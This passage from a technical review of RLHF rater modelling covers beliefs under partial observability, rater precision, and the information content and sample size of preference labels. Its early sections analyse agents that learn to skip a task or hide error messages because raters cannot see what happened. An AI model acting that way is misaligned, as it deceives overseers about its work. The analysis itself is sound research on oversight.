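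In a companion example, silence in the log is a good sign. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a success leaves no trace. A verbose option reports success too, but the rater finds the long log annoying and takes off 1 point. Relative to having Python alone, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failure costs 1. Let p_default be the probability that the rater assigns to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. With a 50% chance of success, the average returns are:

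| Behavior | True return | Apparent return, p_default = 0.1 | Apparent return, p_default = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The agent uses verbose logging if the rater is distrustful and skips installing NumPy if the rater is trusting, with the switch at p_default = 0.3. It never chooses default logging, the best option, because skipping the installation produces the same log as a successful installation with default logging, without the risk of a visible failure.

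Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choice probabilities of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the learned behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula in all but four of the settings they tried. These results confirm the algebra, but testing whether real raters form beliefs like these requires experiments with people.

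### What stays ambiguous when the developer knows the beliefs

If the developer knew B, the natural fix would be to replace the ordinary formula with the belief-based one, which attributes each label to what the rater thought had happened. In the earlier example of the agent that only looked right from one camera angle, praise would then count in favor of the behavior the raters believed they saw.

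This works only if the rater's beliefs distinguish between the relevant outcomes. In the CUDA example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely. The labels then determine only their average value, which is 10. Assigning 10 to both fits the labels perfectly, but so does assigning 30 to a success with error messages discarded and −10 to a success without. A learner that learns the values 30 and −10 will train the agent to discard error messages, even though its model of the rater is correct.

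The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the return function that alter no label probability. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited labels and a correct belief model determine the return function up to a change in this set and an arbitrary constant. In the NumPy example, the set contains only zero, so the labels determine the return function up to a constant.

The researchers compared the two approaches in four settings of these examples. Naive training never found the best policy, while training with the correct belief model found it in three settings. In one of those three, the theory leaves some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the labels lead to worse policies than naive training does, so a correct rater model is not automatically safer than a wrong one.

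### Describing beliefs by features

Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole. If output s has feature i to the degree λ_i(s), and the rater gives that feature the weight R_i, then

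true return: G(s) = Σ λ_i(s) R_i
feedback: F(o) = Σ e_i(o) R_i,

where e_i(o) is the degree to which the rater believes the feature is present. For simplicity, the rater here gives a numerical score instead of a comparison. The developer knows λ and e, observes F, and solves for the weights R.

In this setting, the ambiguity is the set of changes in true returns caused by weight changes that don't affect the feedback. It disappears exactly when every such weight change also leaves all true returns the same. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this holds. A sufficient condition, which is easier to check, is that the true feature values of every possible output are a weighted sum of the values the rater believed were present in the judged outputs.

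The table in the coding example lists what a rater believes about five code samples. Sample 5 contains a vulnerability that the rater misses.

| Sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 (truly 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rater judges only samples 2 to 5, the believed vulnerability is always zero. A weight of −10 on vulnerabilities then fits the feedback as well as a weight of +10, so the learned reward could favor insecure code. Adding sample 1, where the rater notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. If the rater scores sample 1 at −7 and sample 5 at 3, the weight must be −10, because the two samples differ only in the believed vulnerability. The developer can then correct the score of sample 5 from 3 to its true value of −7.

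So the rater can miss some faults as long as they spot each kind at least once. Prior knowledge about the weights can also make up for missing information. For example, if children's stories have four features, three scores are enough when the developer already knows that a child's weight on scariness is the exact opposite of the weight on moral lessons.

The difficulty is that the developer must know a lot. Correcting sample 5 requires knowing that it contains a vulnerability and that the rater missed it. A developer who knew this about every sample would still need the rater's opinion of vulnerabilities, but would hardly need their opinion of the code.

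Two results relax the requirement a little. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though errors in the beliefs are amplified more when the beliefs barely distinguish the outcomes. Lang and Forré show that the developer can replace the rater's true model with a broader one that "covers" it, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model is complete, fitting it to the feedback gives the correct returns, but a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity.

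They suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of large AI models, on the theory that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of these representations. No experiment has tested this yet. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that existing belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which is not feasible for open-ended agent tasks.

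### Raters who judge unfinished work

Raters may see everything that happened and still judge it by a mistaken idea of what comes next. Someone comparing two clips from a chess game will probably prefer the one that ends in the stronger position, even if neither shows a win. The standard model for clips leaves out these expectations and assumes that raters judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it.

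Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters use the bootstrapped return, which adds the future reward that the rater expects from the clip's final state:

score = r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and V contains the rater's beliefs about the future, which may be wrong. The probability that the rater chooses one clip over another is σ of the difference between their scores.

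In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point with every step. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Clip B takes two steps towards the treasure. Clip A has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −2 for B. A sensible rater might well prefer B. But a rater who thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, could prefer A because the treasure then seems one step away.

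An alternative model, cumulative advantage, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. A developer who uses this model and assumes that the rater knows the grid will conclude from a preference for A that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. The bootstrapped model explains the same choice through V, without changing the inferred r.

Labels can separate r from V, even though only their sum affects a choice, because r accumulates along a clip while V depends only on where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the label depends on r alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this. They assume that some reward function describes the rater's preferences over complete futures, and that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following it. Under those assumptions, whenever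 an r and V together reproduce the rater's preferences between clips, that r ranks complete futures correctly.

One test of this used two simulated raters on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls. The learner recovered the same reward from either rater's labels. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of clips that ended in the same state sped up learning, especially when the future rewards the raters expected were large compared with the rewards in the clips.

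The next table shows when each model recovers a reward that matches the rater's preferences, given unlimited labels and a learner with an accurate model of the environment.

| How raters really judge | Fit with partial return | Fit with cumulative advantage | Fit with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
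| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the safest of the three, but it corrects only for the rater's mistaken predictions. It assumes that the rater sees the states in the clip and can tell how good they are. A hidden failure in a log violates that assumption. Marklund and Van Roy leave modeling raters who both mispredict and miss part of the state to future work.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

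What follows a clip also depends on the agent's skill. Imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model a rater who judges each action by the skill they believe the agent has:

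P(first chosen) = σ(β[A1 − A2]),

where A1 and A2 add up, over the steps of each clip, how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would do on average. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ per step.

Suppose a safe move earns 0, and a risky move earns 1 if the agent goes on to win and −1 if it loses. A rater who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time prefers the risky move, because its expected value would be 0.8. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, following the rater's preference has an expected value of −0.2.

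Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can reach, which may be far from perfect. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, and the labels contain no noise, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). This bound is loose in long tasks, where γ = 0.99 gives 100δ.

Simulations on a small grid with cliffs varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the rater believed it did. The table gives the average return after training.

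| Rater's belief | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, which did better when the rater thought it was perfect. When the rater believed that a perfect agent acted randomly half the time, the mistake lowered the result by 4.45 points, while the opposite mistake lowered it by only 1.09.

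Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about ability affect real people's choices. They recruited 259 participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each of 15 pairs showed one video of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, 138 people remained, 46 per group. The analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

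People who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The result fits the theory, but a crash video could also make people care more about safety in general without changing their opinion of this car. As evidence that their opinion did change, the researchers cite written comments on which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated these comments lower for safety after the crash video. This makes a change of belief more likely but doesn't rule out a change in values.

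Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them a representative sample of its recent behavior before they label. Marklund and Van Roy would instead leave raters' beliefs alone and remove their effect statistically. Which approach is better depends on how the developer uses the labels. If the agent plans with its own knowledge of the environment, it needs only the reward, and the rater's forecasts interfere with estimating it. In their simulations, Dandekar and colleagues trained a policy directly on the labels, so any mistaken forecast affected the policy's behavior.

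### Expertise as a precision that varies by question

Specifying beliefs is a lot of work, and sometimes a lower precision is enough. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give each rater a precision that depends on the pair:

P(better output chosen) = σ(β(y1, y2) Δ).

In the simulations, β is highest at the center of a rater's specialty and decreases with distance from it, so a rater who is nearly perfect on one kind of question is close to guessing on another. Some questions fall outside every rater's specialty, and no rater's label gives much information about them.

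A simulated walking robot trained on labels from four such specialists scored 259 on average when the algorithm picked raters at random and 890 when it always asked the most expert one. Real projects can't choose raters this way directly, because nobody knows a person's β in advance, but the difference shows how much performance an algorithm can lose by treating all raters alike.

The idea that a rater's reliability depends on the question is older than RLHF. In a model from *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), each rater's flip rate depends on the pair being compared. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) assumes that a rater who is unreliable on an item picks a label at random. More recently, the workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposed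 adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater is expected to judge a given output, and reported that the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

These models suit raters who are aware that they lack the relevant knowledge. Suppose 20 of 100 raters follow South African politics and have precision β = 1, while the other 80 guess. If the reward gap is Δ = 2, about 58% of the labels favor the Ramaphosa answer. A standard reward model shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.3 but keeps its sign. A model with the right precision for each rater recovers the full gap.

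If the other 80 raters are instead 80% sure that Zuma is still president, only 36% of the labels favor the better answer, and a standard reward model estimates a gap of −0.57. A positive precision that varies by question cannot describe these raters, because it can only reduce their weight to zero.

A negative precision could describe raters who hold false beliefs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models in which each rater has a signed precision, so that the learner reverses the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong. This makes sense for a saboteur, or for someone who misread the instructions and always clicks on the worse answer. But someone who is wrong about one topic, such as South Africa, may be right about everything else, and reversing all their labels would make the correct ones wrong. The sign would have to vary by question. If most raters share the same false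 belief, their agreement favors the wrong answer, and the developer needs an outside source of truth.

### Would time, information or another rater change the answer?

A developer can find out which model to use by collecting labels again on a sample of pairs and changing one condition at a time. One group of raters gets more time, a second gets the missing facts, such as the full log or a recent news article, and a third has relevant expertise but works under the original conditions. This works best when done separately for each type of question, because the same raters may skim when judging tone and lack the knowledge to judge answers about politics.

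| What changes the labels | Likely problem | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Limited attention | A precision for each type of comparison, perhaps with a default |
| More information, after a near-even split | Raters were guessing | A low precision on those questions |
| More information, after a clear majority for the worse output | Raters held a false belief | A belief model, or new labels from informed raters |
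| Only a different rater | Uneven expertise | A precision for each rater and topic |
| Nothing | Probably a close pair | The ordinary Bradley–Terry model |

The raters who are 80% sure of Zuma show why the conditions need to be separate. They are initially correct 23% of the time. If extra time without access to a source doubles their precision, this falls to 8%. If they instead read a recent article that convinces them, and their precision stays the same, it rises to 88%. A developer who offered the extra time and the article together would see a large improvement and might wrongly attribute it to closer reading.

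With 200 labels per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a shift of less than 10 points could easily be chance. The last row of the table also needs caution, because labels that never change can result from either a close pair or a false belief that the experts share and the extra information doesn't address.

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. If two raters have the same facts and enough time but still prefer different answers, they probably have different values, and a model that treats one of them as mistaken would be wrong.

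## Calculating how much one label reveals

A developer who has a rater model can calculate how much information a label will provide before buying it. In the running example, raters split 55–45 on both the close pair (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) and the hidden difference (Δ = 2, β = 0.1). A label costs the same for either pair, but a label on the hidden difference provides about a hundredth as much information about its reward gap. These calculations assume the developer knows β, which developers usually can't determine from labels alone.

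### Four measures of information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If raters choose one output with probability q, the entropy in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A label that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.993 bits for a 55–45 split and 0.527 bits for an 88–12 split. The theory of rational inattention uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

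Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For a label and a reward gap, it equals the entropy of the label minus the entropy that would remain if the gap were known. Suppose a developer thinks the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and the rater has β = 1. To the developer, both labels are equally likely, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knew the gap could predict the label with 88% accuracy, which leaves 0.527 bits of entropy. The label therefore provides 1 − 0.527 = 0.473 bits of information about the gap.

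The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier as a penalty on the policy, also measures the average evidence an observation gives for a true hypothesis over a false one. On the hidden difference, each label for the better output adds βΔ = 0.2 to the log odds that the gap is +2 rather than −2, and each label for the worse output subtracts 0.2. Raters choose the better output 55% of the time, so the average is 0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.02 nats per label. With β = 1, it would be 1.52 nats.

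Fisher information measures how sharply the label's probability responds to a small change in the gap. It is the average squared slope of the log probability, and its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate based on one label can have. For the close pair, the Fisher information is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25.

### Information falls with the square of precision

Xing derives the Fisher information for the attention-scaled model in a few steps:

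1. Let C be 1 if the rater chooses the first output and 0 otherwise, with q = σ(η + βΔ) the probability that C is 1.
2. The slope of the log probability with respect to the log odds is C − q.
3. The average of its square is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q).
4. The log odds change by β for each unit of the gap, so the slope with respect to the gap is β times as large and its square β² times as large.

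The result is

Fisher information about Δ = β²q(1 − q) ≤ β²/4.

Both 55% splits have the same q, so only β² differs. The close pair yields 0.25 per label and the hidden difference 0.0025.

The factor of 100 applies to accuracy in points of reward. The hidden gap is also ten times as large, so the two estimates are equally accurate relative to the gaps they measure, and it is equally hard to tell which output is better. If raters looked up the president's name and reached β = 1, each label on the hidden difference would yield 0.105, or 42 times as much as before. The gain is less than a hundredfold because 88% of the labels would then agree, which lowers q(1 − q).

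Mutual information follows the same law when β is small. It is the average KL divergence between the label's distribution at one particular gap and its distribution averaged over all the gaps the developer considers possible. Write q₀ = σ(η) for the probability that raters choose the first output when the gap is zero. A small β moves this probability by about q₀(1 − q₀)βΔ. For two nearby probabilities, the KL divergence is about their squared difference divided by 2q₀(1 − q₀). Combining the two gives

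mutual information ≈ ½ q₀(1 − q₀) β² Var(Δ) nats,

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap in the developer's prior beliefs. The table compares this approximation with the exact value when the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2 and there is no default.

| Precision β | Correct labels | Exact information (bits) | Approximation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.473 | 0.721 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.160 | 0.180 |
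| 0.25 | 62% | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A default reduces the information in each label even if the developer knows the default's exact size. With η = 2, raters choose the output the default favors 88% of the time when the gap is zero, and q₀(1 − q₀) falls from 0.25 to 0.105. At low precision, each label then provides only 42% as much information as it would without the default.

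### A random label can be uninformative

An unpredictable label can be uninformative. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, where β is always 1, the Fisher information q(1 − q) is largest at an even split, so a developer might look for pairs that divide raters. But a rater who clicks without reading also produces an even split. If β and η are both zero, the label has the maximum entropy of 1 bit and provides no information about the reward.

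The entropy of a label has two parts, the information it provides about the gap and the rater's randomness. In the table's example, the total is always 1 bit. At β = 1 it divides into 0.473 bits of information and 0.527 bits of randomness, and at β = 0.1 into 0.007 and 0.993. A developer who measures only the labels' entropy therefore can't tell the two cases apart.

### What random flips destroy

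A rater may always know which output is better but click on the wrong one with probability ε. If the two outputs are equally likely to be better, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who already knows the right answer, the label still has an entropy of H(ε) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. The label therefore provides 1 − H(ε) bits of information about which output is better. Engineers call this the capacity of the channel, because no other choice of question can get more information from a label with the same error rate.

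Let h be the amount by which the probability of a correct label exceeds one half. On close pairs, h is small, and a label provides about 2h² nats of information about which output is better. Flipping labels with probability ε reduces h to (1 − 2ε)h, so about (1 − 2ε)² of that information remains.

| Flip rate ε | Share of information left on close pairs | Bits per label from an otherwise perfect rater |
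|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.03 |

A flip rate of 0.25 destroys at least three quarters of the information in a label, even though three labels in four are still as the rater intended. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, explain why random flips at rate ε never preserve more than (1 − 2ε)² of the information, whatever the original labels were about. At a flip rate of 0.1, an otherwise perfect rater's labels keep 53% of the information, below the maximum of 64%.

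Information losses at successive stages compound. If a rater clicks on the wrong output 10% of the time and a software error then reverses 10% of the recorded labels, the combined flip rate is 18%, and at most 41% of the information remains. Polyanskiy and Wu start from the data-processing inequality, which implies that no calculation on the labels can contain more information about the reward than the labels themselves, so a bigger reward model can't recover the information lost to the flips.

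Flips harm estimates of large gaps the most. With β = 1, a flip rate of 0.1 leaves 64% of the Fisher information at a gap near 0, 43% at a gap of 2 and 11% at a gap of 4. On an easy pair, the size of the gap can be estimated only from how rarely raters misjudge the pair, and accidental clicks far outnumber those few misjudgments.

### Too precise to measure the gap

If raters never made mistakes, they would always choose the better output, whether it was better by 1 point or by 100. Their labels would show the order of the two outputs but not how far apart they are.

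For a fixed gap, the Fisher information β²q(1 − q) therefore rises with β at first and then falls. Write x = βΔ and assume no default. The information is then proportional to x²σ(x)σ(−x), and setting its derivative to zero gives

x tanh(x/2) = 2,

which has the solution x ≈ 2.4. At that point the rater is right 92% of the time. The next table shows both kinds of information for a gap of 2. The column on order assumes that +2 and −2 are equally likely beforehand.

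| Precision β | Correct labels | Information about order (bits) | Fisher information about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.996 | 0.005 |

The rater with β = 4 establishes the order after very few labels, but each label gives only about twice as much information about the size of the gap as one from the rater with β = 0.1.

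Fisher information measures how much a label reveals when the approximate gap, including its sign, is already known. Without that knowledge, one label reveals even less about the gap's size. In the bar-tilting experiment that Xing analyzed, where positive and negative gaps were equally common, a label contained 0.33 bits about the signed gap and only 0.0001 bits about its size.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of this result in *Human irrationality*. A person chooses between one option worth θ, where θ is a whole number from 1 to N, and another worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first option, so the choice contains no information about θ. A person who follows the logistic rule takes it with probability σ(βθ). This probability is different for every θ, so anyone who knows it exactly can work out θ and gain all log N units of information.

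The proof is about exact choice probabilities, which a developer could learn only from unlimited labels. A single label reveals much less. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and β = 1, one label provides 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to determine θ.

Chan and colleagues also found that systematic errors can be informative. They simulated a driver merging into traffic and asked how well an observer could infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four weights, which revealed less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to identify the weight. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight on speed was large enough and merged normally otherwise, which revealed about 1 bit. The observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. In other simulations, they found that treating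 a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing from them.

### Choosing among raters of different precision

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an algorithm can use this effect. The algorithm estimated how much a simulated population valued a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It could query 21 simulated teachers, with known precisions evenly spaced from 0 to 4. For each of 100 random pairs of restaurants, it queried the teacher whose answer would, by its calculation, improve the estimate most. The researchers repeated the procedure 100 times with different true preferences.

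This method did better than always asking the most precise teacher, always asking the teacher with β = 1, or choosing a teacher at random. On average, the algorithm began with precise teachers, who quickly establish which features people like, and moved to less precise ones as its estimate narrowed. Barnett and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth for any mix of positive, finite precisions, but their evidence that a less precise teacher can be more informative is numerical.

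The values of β are specific to the task, as they are for the noisy rater in B-Pref. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so a typical gap between two restaurants was about 30 points. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 is right more than 99% of the time.

Imprecision is an advantage only when the pair is fixed, so it is not a reason to hire careless raters. A developer who can choose the pairs does better with precise raters and smaller gaps. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, a rater with β = 4 yields a Fisher information of 3.4, compared with 0.36 for a rater with β = 1.2.

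Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same idea to rank players from the results of games. In the Bradley–Terry model, a game gives at most e^−Δ of information about a player's skill, where Δ is the skill gap between the two players, so games between badly mismatched players reveal very little. The paper's algorithm first sorts players into leagues of similar ability and then estimates skills within each league.

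For outputs, this suggests measuring a large gap in steps. With β = 1, four labels on a single pair with a gap of 8 give a Fisher information of 0.0013. If three other outputs divide that gap into four steps of 2, one label on each step gives 0.026, about 20 times as much. The method works only if log odds add across steps, which fails if raters pay more attention to some steps than to others.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

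Precision also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. A person who demonstrates a task picks one course of action from a huge number, so a demonstration would seem to provide more information than a choice between two options.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal more than comparisons only if people act well enough. Their simulated person moved around a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colors, and the learner had to infer the reward for each color from 1,000 candidate reward functions. For each value of β, the researchers calculated the expected information from the best question of each type, using the same β for both. Demonstrations provided more information at high values of β, and comparisons did at low values.

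A simpler example shows why. The true reward depends on one of N features, and for each feature a person can take one of two extreme actions or one of 2K cautious ones. Extreme actions reveal much more about the person's preferences. Someone giving a demonstration can take any action, and at β = 0 they choose uniformly at random, so only one demonstration in K + 1 is extreme, or 10% when K = 9. A comparison can offer just the two extreme actions, but the learner has to guess which feature to ask about and is right only one time in N. In the settings plotted, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons once β rose above about 1. With only one feature, the learner doesn't have to guess, and comparisons are more informative at every β.

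Both calculations assume that comparisons and demonstrations are equally precise, but real people may be better at one of them. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people for five comparisons and five demonstrations under each of five reward functions. Their comparisons were close to optimal, while their demonstrations were noisier. But the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are harder in general. The calculations also count information per question and ignore how long each question takes to answer, which probably understates the case for comparisons.

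### Which pairs to send to raters

The same measures can guide the choice of pairs. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score a question by its mutual information with the reward:

entropy of the predicted label − average entropy of the label if the reward were known.

The best question makes the first term high, because the learner can't predict the answer, and the second term low, because the rater would find the question easy.

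An older method, volume removal, in effect uses only the first term. It favors questions whose possible answers all look equally likely to the learner. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical options gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer reveals nothing. A less extreme example is a household robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better divides the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

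The researchers tested both methods on people: 15 judged simulated cars and ball-throwing robots, and 12 judged a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the mutual information questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also compared the resulting behavior and preferred what the robot had learned from the mutual information questions (p < 0.05).

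Easy questions and comparisons between outputs of similar value serve different purposes. If a developer doesn't know which output is better, a label on a pair with a large gap in value can provide almost one bit of information. If the developer already knows the order and needs to estimate the size of the gap, labels on closer pairs provide more information.

The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the rater model, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a learner is unsure whether the gap is +2 or −2 on each of two questions. One is about tone, where raters have β = 1, and the other is about a fact they rarely check, where β = 0.1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both expects 0.47 bits from each. It gets 0.47 bits from the question about tone but only 0.007 from the one about the fact. Raters' answers about the fact are split almost evenly, so the learner stays uncertain and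 may keep asking. Xing concludes that clever selection of questions can't make up for raters' inattention.

An even split among raters therefore indicates a useful pair only if the raters were attentive enough. If the split changes when a few raters get the relevant source, giving it to everyone may be worth the extra time. In the factual example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the information per label by 66. Even if checking the source makes each label take ten times as long, raters provide more than six times as much information per hour.

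## Predicting the loss from the number and quality of labels

A developer who knows how much information each label provides can estimate how many labels a project needs. With some kinds of rater error, the loss shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, but with others it levels off above zero no matter how many labels are collected.

### Labels needed to order two outputs

Suppose a developer knows the size δ of a reward gap but not which output is better, and accepts an error probability of at most α. For a rater with a known precision β and no default, Xing proves that the number of labels must satisfy

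n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)],

where tanh(x) is close to x for small x and approaches 1 for large x. The proof has four steps:

1. A single label adds, on average, βδ tanh(βδ/2) nats of evidence for the true order. This is the KL divergence between the label's distribution at a gap of δ and its distribution at −δ.
2. Evidence from independent labels adds up, so n labels provide n times as much.
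3. To err with probability at most α whichever output is better, a test needs some event, such as "most labels favor the first output", whose probability differs by at least 1 − 2α between the two cases.
4. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half the total evidence. Solving for n gives the bound.

The table uses α = 0.05. Its last column gives the number of labels with which a majority vote reaches the same error probability. This is the number of labels the developer actually needs, because a majority vote is the best possible test in this setting.

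| Precision β | Gap δ | Xing's minimum | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 82 | about 270 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The third row describes the hidden difference from the running example. The close pair has the same βδ and needs just as many labels. If raters look up the president's name and reach β = 1, three labels are enough instead of 270.

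When βδ is small, the number of labels required grows as 1/(βδ)². Xing therefore notes that no fixed number of labels is enough for every pair unless the developer can guarantee a minimum level of attention.

### Spreading labels over many outputs

A reward model learns many scores at once, and a label on one pair helps to place other outputs too. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how accurately anyone can estimate the scores of d outputs from n labels when the developer chooses the pairs in advance. Their results cover both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's. They are minimax rates, meaning the smallest error that the best method can guarantee in the worst case. For rewards within a fixed range, the squared error in the gap, averaged over the pairs that raters compared, is of order

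d/(β²n).

The noise level corresponds to 1/β. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the typical error. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, and another method can improve on it only by a constant factor.

The same rate applies when raters give numerical scores instead of comparisons. A comparison provides at most one bit and a score can provide more, but this difference affects only the constant factor. A developer can therefore choose between them based on how noisy each kind of answer is, regardless of the project's size.

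The error on pairs that nobody compared depends on the comparison graph, which links two outputs whenever raters compare them. Shah and colleagues summarize the graph by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that records how often raters compare each pair. When λ₂ is close to zero, the graph nearly splits into separate groups. The total squared error over all d scores is at most of order d/(β²nλ₂).

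Suppose a developer can collect 900 labels comparing ten almost equally good outputs, and raters have β = 1. The developer could arrange the outputs in a chain and collect 100 labels for each of the nine neighboring pairs. The developer could also compare one reference output with each of the nine others, again with 100 labels per pair, or collect 20 labels for each of the 45 possible pairs.

| Design | λ₂ | Standard error on a compared pair | Largest standard error on any pair |
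|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.011 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One reference output | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 0.222 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three designs are equally accurate on the pairs that raters compared. But errors accumulate along the chain, so the gap between its two ends is three times as uncertain as when raters compare all pairs. Comparing neighbors would become worthwhile again if the outputs differed a lot, as it is when measuring a large gap in steps.

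### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers often draw N outputs for a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes how N affects the accuracy of the reward model. A larger N widens the differences between the learned scores, so the ranking can stay correct despite more estimation error. But a larger N also concentrates the comparisons on a few excellent outputs, so the data contain little information about the order of the rest.

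The guaranteed estimation error is proportional to 1/(N²λ), where λ measures how well the comparisons cover the pairs that matter in use. As N increases, N² grows slowly, while λ can shrink exponentially. A large N therefore helps when comparisons are scarce, but a small N is often better when they are plentiful.

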